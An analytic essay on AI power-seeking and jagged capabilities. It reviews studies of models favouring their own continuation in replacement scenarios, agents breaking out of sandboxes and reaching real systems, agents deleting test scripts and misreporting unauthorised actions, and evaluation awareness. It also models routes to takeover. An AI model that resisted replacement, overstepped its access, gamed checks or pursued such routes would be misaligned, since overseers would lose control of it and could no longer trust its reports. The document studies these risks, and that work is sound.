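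A case counted as self-preservation if the model recommended both keeping the old system when it was the old system and switching when it was the new one. A model that answered at random would score 25 percent. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without first reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40 percent.

When models played the system already in use, they often defended it by citing switching costs that weren't in the scenario. They ignored such costs when they played the replacement. Migliarini and colleagues also asked several of the models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. The models' verdicts usually matched the ones they gave as the replacement, so the bias came mostly from playing the system in use.

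But the prompt assigns the model a role. A model told that it is the company's current system, and asked whether the company should keep it, may argue for being kept much as an actor or a lawyer would argue for an assigned side. The model also has no goal in these scenarios that surviving would help it achieve. The study is therefore better evidence that models take the side they are given than that they work out why survival is useful.

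Reasoning usually weakened the bias, which supports this interpretation. If models favoured themselves because they had recognised an instrumental reason to survive, more reasoning would probably strengthen the bias. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 85.6 percent without reasoning to 41.6 percent with it, and gpt-oss-20b's fell from 69.8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at its highest.

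A model with a low score may also have poor judgment. When the researchers used real models' names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results than its own.

How often a model favours itself when giving advice can also differ from how often it seeks power when acting. A chat version of GPT-5.2 favoured itself in 61.3 percent of these scenarios, while GPT-5.2 sought power in 1.54 percent of tasks in *SysAdmin*. Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate in one study and the lowest in the other, though the first tested it without reasoning and the second with reasoning.

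### How the rate changes during training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) tested 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. The researchers gave each version the same 76 written scenarios about matters such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. An AI judge then scored whether each answer contained reasoning of that kind.

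| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. By the end of training, the model had stopped giving power-seeking answers in 13 scenarios where it had given them after the first stage, and had started giving them in three others. The rate of power-seeking answers also fell in a version with about four times as many parameters, from 35.5 percent after the first stage to 22.4 percent at the end.

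This is evidence against the simple view that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek power more. But it only weakly tests Ngo and colleagues' worry about training that rewards gathering resources, because training a model to solve mathematics problems does not reward it for gathering resources.

The height of the peak is very uncertain. At step 200, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers, barely better than chance, compared with 88 percent for the final model. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, roughly 800 words. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason longer, so some later answers may have been cut off before the model reached a plan.

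Many of the scenarios also prompt the behaviour they test for. In one, the question is how an AI would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including by steps people might not notice. A model that describes such steps may just be answering the question.

### Capability, particular skills or training

The most capable models don't have the highest rates of power-seeking in these experiments. In *Instrumental Choices*, for example, GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, while Gemini 3 Flash did so most often.

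Migliarini and colleagues list each model's score on a test of graduate-level science next to its self-preservation rate. Across the 23 models, the correlation between the two is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Size may still affect the rate within a model family, since the larger OLMo-3 model had a higher rate than the smaller one both after the first stage of training and at the end.

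None of these studies measured models' separate skills and compared them with how often the models sought power, so the evidence about particular skills is indirect. Prunty and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at action planning than the other systems they tested, yet it took shortcuts about as often as the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. Planning ability alone therefore doesn't seem to determine how often a model takes shortcuts.

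The clearest case of a weakness that prevents misbehaviour is Grok 4 Fast in *SysAdmin*. It gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and never opened the test files, so it couldn't tamper with them. GPT-5.2, by contrast, deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns. Azarm and colleagues conclude that cheating on tests requires ability, motivation and persistence. Grok 4 Fast's lack of persistence also made it less useful, since it completed at most 43 percent of its tasks.

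Other weaknesses raise the rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor grasp of its assignment did, and any weakness that makes honest attempts fail might too. So we can't predict from an agent's unevenness alone whether it will overreach more or less than an agent with more even capabilities.

Of the possible influences on these rates, training has the best evidence. Qwen3-30B comes in two versions built from the same base model, one of them trained to reason before answering. The reasoning version favoured itself in 33.2 percent of the replacement scenarios, while the other version favoured itself in 76.6 percent. In the OLMo-3 results, the same model's rate also rose and fell as its training continued.

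The largest change is in Anthropic's own tests. The company places agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what they can reach, and deliberately leaves a weak point in it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 results, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 percent.

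Lack of skill did not limit the newer model's overreach. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which overreached at about the same rate, 3.3 percent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise describes a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities and less inclined to exploit them.

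*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests in which an agent gets a routine task and something outside its sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models.

A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, gives results from more than 1,700 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8 percent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6 to 1.6 percent. These rates are lower than 39 and 3.1 percent, probably because they count only unauthorised use, but they show the same decline.

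Anthropic is not certain what caused the decline. According to 杨, its researchers think training models to respect boundaries may have helped. The company also found that agents made 68 to 96 percent fewer attempts to reach outside the sandbox when a prompt described the sandbox and its rules and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Unclear limits may therefore have caused many of these attempts, as in the shutdown dispute.

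### A drive to appear successful

An agent that breaks a clear rule because doing so is useful may not be seeking power in the sense that worries people. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research post based mostly on hard tasks given to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports that these models often skipped the difficult parts of a job and then implied that they had finished. The post suggests that training on work that is hard to check has taught them to look successful. It attributes this to a jumble of learned tendencies and argues that the models probably don't have coherent goals of their own or sabotage work on purpose.

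Several results from *Instrumental Choices* fit this account. Agents usually took the shortcut after the official route had failed, when reporting honestly would have meant admitting failure. Some then misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". In the follow-up, it switched on a maintenance override, completed the rollout and then switched the override off. An agent seeking lasting power would have had a reason to leave the override on, though switching it off could also have helped to hide what had happened.

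The follow-up did not separate the two explanations. In one version, the agent could complete its job by formally reporting that it was stuck. An agent that mainly wants to appear successful should do this instead of taking a shortcut. Shortcuts did fall from 13 of 18 runs to 4, but they fell just as far after the simple reminder, which gave the agent no new way to succeed.

The two explanations also overlap. Appearing successful could be a final goal, and an agent that takes another team's credits to look successful is seeking resources for an instrumental reason. The explanations differ in how much power the agent's goal requires. An agent that only wants this week's report to look good has little use for control of the company. Redwood Research still considers the tendency dangerous, because more capable models might learn to pursue the appearance of success over longer periods and eventually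 tamper with whoever judges them.

### Incidents outside the simulation

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

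OpenAI has publicly reported incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* refers to one from July 2026, in which several OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems.

These cases show that agents can gain real access that nobody meant them to have, which no simulation can establish. They are weaker evidence about motives, because the tests asked the agents to break into systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed what it had been told might have thought every target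 was fake.

Such incidents also seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from tests and training, and found no others as severe as those four. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the unwanted actions it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, and that they served the user's task rather than a separate goal. That rate is far below the 12.7 percent in the sandbox test, as we would expect if agents seldom get such an opportunity in ordinary work. Anthropic's searches and monitoring may have missed some incidents.

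### Models that suspect a test

An agent may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. This matters most for the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent, which could mean that newer models overreach less or that they are better at recognizing a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether training or awareness of the test explains why newer models behaved better.

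How often models appear to suspect a test depends on how researchers look for it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs out of 1,680 in which a model clearly mentioned a test, and in ten of them it did not take the shortcut. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, researchers used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped some choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

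That omission matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios, always behaved well in those, and was no more suspicious of tempting scenarios than of others. Its overreach rate in the remaining scenarios would then be 3.1/0.57, or about 5.4 percent, still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. To explain the whole fall, suspicion would have to prevent about 92 percent of the overreach that would otherwise have occurred. That could happen if the model became suspicious mainly when it saw a tempting opportunity, which is plausible because a password left just outside a sandbox may well look like a test.

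Researchers can test whether models behave better when they recognise an evaluation by weakening the models' internal signal that they are being evaluated. Migliarini and colleagues did this with two open models. The rate of self-preservation stayed at about 56 percent in one and fell from 33 to 22 percent in the other, though the second model's results varied a lot between runs. However, both models were only giving advice, and they rarely mentioned being tested even before the signal was weakened. The same experiment on Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox would be much more informative.

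## Which combinations of abilities would let an agent gain dangerous power

An agent that takes another team's computing credits gains a little power, but it would need vastly more to endanger humanity. Whether an agent with uneven abilities could get that much depends on how its strengths and weaknesses combine. One severe weakness might stop it, or it might be able to make up for its weaknesses with one great strength.

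### Weakest links and strongest links

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although nearly everything else on board worked. The economist Michael Kremer later named a model of production after it. In the O-ring model, making something takes several steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the product. Suppose an agent carries out step *i* of a plan correctly with probability $q_i$, and the steps are independent. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

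$$P_{\text{all}} = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

*On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay by Dominic Coey, applies this model to AI agents, which have to complete tasks in sequence. An agent that is much worse than people at any one task in the sequence can't do much on its own, however good it is at the rest.

In other situations one success is enough. Coey's example is a scientific problem whose solution is easy to check, since a single correct proof settles the question and the failed attempts cost little. If any of the *n* steps would do the job by itself, the chance of success is

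$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n)$$

If each of four steps succeeds half the time, the agent succeeds 6 percent of the time when it needs all four and 94 percent of the time when it needs only one.

Suppose the cost-cutting agent's chance of doing well enough is 0.99 for coding, 0.9 for planning, 0.4 for modelling people and 0.3 for persistence. An even agent with the same average would have a chance of about 0.65 for every skill.

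| What the route to power requires | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| All four skills | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Modelling people and persistence | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Coding and planning | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Any one of the four skills | More than 0.99 | 0.98 |

The uneven agent does worse when it needs all four skills because, for a given average, a product is largest when the numbers are equal. But it is about twice as likely as the even agent to succeed on a route that requires only coding and planning. Two people who agree about what an agent can do could therefore disagree about how dangerous it is, because they disagree about which routes to power exist. The jaggedness index can't be used to resolve this disagreement, since it doesn't depend on which skills a route requires.

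The uneven agent can be the more worrying of the two even if the shorter route, which requires only coding and planning, probably doesn't exist. Suppose we are sure that a route requiring all four skills exists. If each agent would find and take the shorter route if it existed, the uneven agent is more likely to succeed as long as the shorter route has more than about a 13 percent chance of existing.

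Suppose an agent has a 40 percent chance of winning over any one person. Its chance of winning over five people in a row is then only about 1 percent. No real skill has a single fixed chance of success, and the chances also depend on who is trying to stop the agent.

### Whether routes to power need every skill

Morris and colleagues mostly expect the worst harms to require several skills at once. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, knowledge of the field and technical ability. They suggest that a specialist agent is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities, because the specialist would still depend on people, who could watch it.

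For the same reason, they want developers to track a system's "floor", meaning its general level of ability, as well as its highest peaks. A rising floor could indicate that the system is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They also think that a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning ability to have a large effect on society, even if it excels at mathematics. All of this is conjecture so far, and they leave open whether a merely competent floor could be dangerous when combined with the right peaks.

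An agent's weak skill doesn't make it safe if it can gain power by a route that doesn't need that skill. In the illustration, the uneven agent's weakest skill is at 0.3 and the even agent's is at 0.65, so someone who compared only their weakest skills would worry about the even agent. That is correct for the route that needs all four skills but badly wrong for the route that needs only coding and planning.

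Coey has a related objection to judging AI by its worst performance. If a system is very uneven, then by the time its worst skill reaches human level, its other skills will be far above that level. Coey considers waiting for the worst skill to catch up "closer to the opposite of caution", because the signal arrives so late.

Routes to power can also change while an agent's abilities stay the same. Companies have a financial reason to reorganise work into sequences of tasks that AI does well, and Coey expects them to create new sequences on which agents are superhumanly capable. The same reorganisation could shorten a route to power. Suppose the cost-cutting agent's company requires twelve department heads to approve shutting down machines. This protects the company from an agent that is bad with people. If the company replaces the approvals with an automatic permissions system to save time,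 the agent would have to solve a software problem instead of persuading people.

### Power that comes from other people

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) supports the view that nearly all routes to dangerous power depend on society. Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate knowledge and coordinate with one another, and much less because of individual cleverness. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can buy drinks from the other side of the world. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than one person to match the achievements of a whole society.

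Differences in intelligence within a society also seem to matter less than one might think. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also help a person gain power, and an AI agent may have none of them. People have good reason not to trust an agent whose values they can't check, so they may refuse to give it positions that would help it gain more power.

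Two further points in Grace's essay apply to an agent whose advantage lies in a few skills. First, the agent should be compared with people who have good AI tools, since a company can defend its servers with a program that codes as well as the attacker. Second, some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. No agent can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, and predicting human behaviour very far ahead may be impossible.

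In the terms of the illustration, Grace is saying that most routes to great power include steps that depend on what other people allow. This is a good reason to doubt that a very strong coder would take over quickly, but a weaker reason to think AI agents couldn't gain power at all. The comparisons with human earnings cover a narrow range of ability, and none of the people in them could copy themselves. Grace also thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and coordinating, and accepts that they might take power in the long run if nothing else changes.

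People may also give an agent power it couldn't have gained alone. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that companies will give more capable systems more access and less supervision, because doing so is productive. If an agent's abilities are uneven, they will probably do this first where it is strongest. A company wouldn't put the cost-cutting agent in charge of supplier negotiations after it had botched a few, but it might well give the agent control of all the servers. The agent would then have control where it could use it most, without having had to persuade anyone.

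The number of skills a route needs also depends on how much power the agent seeks. An agent may need little more than technical skill to start a few unauthorised copies of itself. Keeping them running for months while security staff look for them also takes persistence and some ability to predict what the staff will do. This fits METR's conclusion that in early 2026 a rogue deployment was easier to start than to make robust. Agents already seem able to gain small amounts of power by routes that need few skills. It is much less clear whether any such route leads to enough power to endanger humanity, and nobody has a way of listing all the routes. Underestimating an agent would do the most harm if researchers were reassured by a weakness that turned out not to matter.

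### How easy a takeover has to be

Success also affects whether an agent would try. Carlsmith's 2024 framework describes the choice in terms of five factors:

- how satisfied the agent would be with its best option that doesn't involve a takeover;
- how much more it would value the world after a successful takeover;
- how much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
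- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how bad it would find a failed attempt.

Carlsmith mainly argues that people who make the classic arguments for AI risk say little about most of these factors because they assume an AI so capable that it could take over very easily, by many different routes and with almost no chance of failure. If an AI were that capable, even a trivial benefit could make a takeover worthwhile. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's example of an AI that has the goal of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

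The example stops working once a takeover has a small risk of failure. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that it has made a paperclip. A takeover could raise that to 100 percent at best. If the attempt has a 1 percent chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the paperclip's chance of existing falls to 99 percent, so the AI does better not to attempt a takeover.

Having many routes to power matters as much as having a high chance of success. Suppose developers give an agent a strong aversion to breaking into computers. An agent that is good at everything can look for another route, perhaps persuading people to give it control. The uneven agent in the illustration has a 0.89 chance of success through coding and planning, but if its aversion rules that route out, its best remaining chance is 0.12, through modelling people and persistence. The even agent would still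 have a 0.42 chance. A single well-placed aversion can therefore hold back an uneven agent much more than an even one, provided that the developers know which route the uneven agent would take and that the aversion holds in unfamiliar situations.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between valuing a takeover in general and valuing the kind that is available. A person might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not one they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Similarly, an agent that is much better at breaking systems than at running the institutions that depend on them might be able to seize a country's power grid and payment systems, but be unable to keep engineers at work or shops open. That takeover would have little value to an agent whose goal depends on a functioning economy. An agent whose goal doesn't depend on people would have less reason to avoid it.

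### Near-absolute power

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Most real options can't be ranked because they trade one kind of power for another. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, involves no such trade-off, and no agent can do better, whatever its goals. Because a small change in an agent's options makes only a small change in how much it values them, an agent would value nearly absolute power almost as much.

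The easy-to-please agent is happy with nine of ten outcomes, and the hard-to-please agent is happy with only one. Both would get a utility of 1 from absolute power, so both would accept it if they had to give up nothing to get it.

The easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents differ in how much risk they would take to get absolute power. Suppose a failed attempt has a utility of 0. The easy-to-please agent can already get a utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, so it has no reason to take any risk. The hard-to-please agent can get only 0.25 without absolute power, so it will try to get absolute power whenever its chance of success is above 25 percent. Now suppose the uneven agent is hard to please. If absolute power required all four skills, its chance would be 11 percent, and it would not try. If coding and planning were enough, its chance would be 89 percent, and it would try.

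Tarsney contrasts this with a world like today's, in which many parties hold some power and none has a chance of getting nearly all of it. Seeking power in such a world is risky and can mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life, so knowing that power is useful to most agents might not help much in predicting what they will do. An agent whose weaknesses keep it dependent on people is probably in this position.

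An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. An agent that gets useful permissions from a willing company isn't yet in such a contest, but it would be if it refused to give them back.

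### Failed attempts that still do great harm

An agent can do enormous damage without gaining lasting control. It has to get far fewer things right to shut down a hospital network or release a pathogen than to take over, and a takeover also requires it to keep succeeding while people try to stop it. People can't always undo the damage from a single attack.

Morris and colleagues call the combination of superhuman skill and little grasp of context the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure of Jewish legend, which has great strength but no common sense. The more skilled such an agent is, the more damage it can do, and its poor grasp of context makes it more likely to do damage it didn't foresee or want. For example, the cost-cutting agent could shut down the machines that run a hospital's appointment system because they looked idle, without seeking power over the hospital.

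A weakness can therefore make some dangers less likely and others more likely. An agent that judges people poorly is less likely to succeed at a takeover that depends on them. But it can cause more accidents and make more attempts that are bound to fail, because it doesn't see how others will react. An agent can also affect people it has no reason to control, as Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute test that Anthropic assessed.

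A failed attempt to gain power can warn people about an agent. An agent with an 11 percent chance of success will fail about eight times for every success, so people will probably see it fail first. An agent with an 89 percent chance will probably succeed on its first attempt. An agent is therefore safer if its weaknesses affect its route to power, both because it succeeds less often and because it is likely to reveal its intentions before it succeeds.

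That depends on people noticing. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for break-ins to real systems during tests, it found only three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in records the search had missed, and the company didn't discover it until August. This suggests that a developer can overlook a serious incident for more than half a year, although none of the four was an attempt to take over.

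### People who misuse a narrow strength

A person who wants to cause harm can supply whatever an AI system lacks. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert needs only an AI that is very good at biology, not a general one, to develop a new biological weapon. The same goes for large-scale cyberattacks. The article predicts that if AI remains uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest.

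The O-ring model shows why. A criminal might have a 0.9 chance of doing well enough at each of planning, modelling people and persistence, but only a 0.05 chance at coding. For a crime that requires all four skills, the criminal's chance of success is about 4 percent. If the uneven agent does the coding, that chance rises to 72 percent, compared with 11 percent for the agent alone. The agent only has to do what the criminal asks, so it doesn't need any goals of its own.

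Some weaknesses make an agent easier to misuse. Coey mentions an agent that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging whether a user means harm. An agent that is bad at modelling people may be less able to take over by itself but easier for a criminal to fool.

The article in Transformer says that loss of control, unlike misuse, requires general AI, but it offers no argument for this. The claim would be true if every route to taking control required a wide range of skills. But if one route requires only coding and planning, a system could be far from general and still be dangerous without a human accomplice. The case for worrying about misuse is stronger because it doesn't depend on such a route existing.

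### When weakness is the main safeguard

Some of the best-informed judgments about current systems rely on their weaknesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm because they are misaligned, or have aims their developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

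METR staff reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agree that the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They give much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions.

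An earlier test gives some idea of the limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. These weaknesses in judgment and sustained work are much like the cost-cutting agent's, although METR was testing research ability, not the ability to take over.

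If such weaknesses are what keeps the risk low, a single improvement could raise it a great deal. Here is what happens to the uneven agent's chance of success on the route that needs all four skills when someone improves one or both of its weak ones:

| Change | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| Coding rises from 0.99 to 1 | 0.11 |
| Modelling people rises from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.24 |
| Persistence rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.32 |
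| Both weak skills rise to 0.9 | 0.72 |

Making the agent even better at coding barely raises its chance of success. Fixing its persistence triples that chance, and then fixing its model of people adds another 40 percentage points. In the O-ring model, improving one skill helps more when the other skills are already good, so fixing the last serious weakness has the largest effect. A developer who saw the risk rise only modestly after the first fix could badly underestimate the effect of the second.

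An improvement might also arrive without warning. Anthropic says its argument is limited because relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in November that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A finding that July's models were too weak to be dangerous is therefore not much evidence about the next generation, or even about the same models once somebody finds a way around their weaknesses.

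Safeguards multiply into an agent's chance of success in the same way as skills. If a monitoring system independently stopped nine attempts in ten, the fully repaired agent's chance would fall from 72 percent to about 7 percent, lower than the unrepaired agent's chance without monitoring. METR's judgment is uncomfortable because it doesn't rest on a safeguard that effective.

### Risk at different levels of research automation

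Redwood Research roughly estimates how quickly the risk might grow, assuming that a developer makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment but still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. It expresses the risk as an equivalent chance of AI takeover, so a 5 percent risk is as bad as a 5 percent chance of takeover.

| What the AI systems can do | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
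| Make AI research three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | 5% |
| Just manage to automate AI research fully | 25% |

The estimates rise a hundredfold because several things increase together. More capable systems are more likely to have hidden aims of their own, companies give them more access, and they are better at gaining power if they try. If the risk were the product of three factors like these, each would need to grow only about 4.6 times for the risk to grow 100 times.

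The figures are one person's guesses, and Redwood Research calls them very uncertain. It is also hard to say where current systems fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. This suggests that Anthropic was near the first level, but the two measures differ, since capabilities also depend on a company's computing power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

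The levels describe what a system does for AI research, which is only part of its capability profile. A system could fully automate that research and still be poor at predicting politicians, generals or the public. If every route to a takeover required that skill, 25 percent would be too high for such a system, unless it could use its research ability to fix this weakness.

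## Whether an uneven agent can make up for its weaknesses

If the cost-cutting agent can't cut the bill because it has trouble with people and long projects, it has a reason to get better at them. An uneven profile may therefore give an agent a further instrumental goal of acquiring the skills it lacks. Bostrom counts cognitive enhancement among the shared instrumental goals, but an agent with a serious weakness can gain more from it than an agent without one. On the route to power that needs all four skills, raising the uneven agent's persistence from 0.3 to 0.4 improves its chance of success by a third, while raising one of the even agent's skills by 0.1 improves its chance by only about 15 percent.

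However, better persistence doesn't help an agent on a route that needs only coding and planning. To fix a weakness, the agent also has to notice it. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a Gemini model that sold merchandise online and then wrote a blog post about the technical bugs it had met, such as a publish button that didn't respond. All but one of these bugs were the model's own failures to click in the right place. An agent that blames the website for such errors has no reason to work on its clicking. Some weaknesses also make themselves harder to fix, since an agent that loses track of long projects will probably lose track of one meant to improve its persistence.

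### Bostrom's superpowers

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes what each is for:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
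| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is far better at the corresponding task than the rest of civilization combined. The cost-cutting agent writes better code than any engineer, but that isn't enough to qualify.

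Bostrom thinks that skill at intelligence amplification could produce the other five skills, so an AI that was very good at AI research but very bad with people could build itself social skills. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier guide in the series, gives Bostrom's terms for this. Two systems can differ in their "direct reach", meaning what they are good at now, and still have the same "indirect reach", because each could develop the other's abilities. If so, we can infer little from an agent's present weaknesses about what it will be able to do later.

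Bostrom is less sure that an AI could have just one superpower for long. An AI that designs new technology may also need to understand what people are asking for and cope with unexpected failures. AI research requires similar skills, and METR found Mythos 5's judgment inadequate on an open-ended research task. An agent's weak skills may therefore limit its ability to do the research meant to improve them.

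The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence would bring a large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

### Does the skill that grows bring the others with it?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out what this kind of argument requires, without assuming that there is such a thing as general intelligence. There must be a capacity *G* that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more still. The capacity we care about, *H*, must then track *G* at least loosely. For every level *y* of *H*, there must be a level *x* of *G* high enough that

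$$G(a) > x \ \Rightarrow\ H(a) > y$$

for every system *a* of the relevant kind. If both conditions hold and nothing interferes, *G* explodes and *H* explodes with it. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for *G* and some specific reasoning ability for *H*.

The second condition can fail even if *H* keeps improving. Suppose that each time the cost-cutting agent doubles its programming ability, its chance of predicting people correctly rises by half as much as the time before, from 0.4 to 0.5, then to 0.55, then to 0.575. The chance never passes 0.6, however well the agent programs. The agent's ability to predict people could well level off like this, because some of what it needs to know about a manager isn't in any data it can get.

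The correlations between abilities in existing models don't settle whether an uneven agent can make up for its weaknesses, because developers trained those models for many purposes at once. An agent that modified itself to program better might improve at little else.

Chalmers also offers a weaker condition, under which *G* only has to track the ability to *create* systems with *H*. The cost-cutting agent could then build a second system that is good with people, even if it stayed bad with them itself. But it would have trouble checking whether the second system worked. If it can't tell a shrewd letter to the finance director from a clumsy one, it needs an outside measure of success, such as records of how thousands of managers replied to similar letters. The second system might also have different goals, which the agent would struggle to notice.

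Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that any such capacity would amplify itself for long. Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold, so the industry had to spend vastly more on research to keep doubling the power of its chips. Physical limits such as heat eventually slow progress too. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. A single bottleneck can limit the whole system. If engineers made nine tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous and couldn't speed up the rest, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast.

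Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's main evidence for self-amplification. Chalmers argues that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computing machines.

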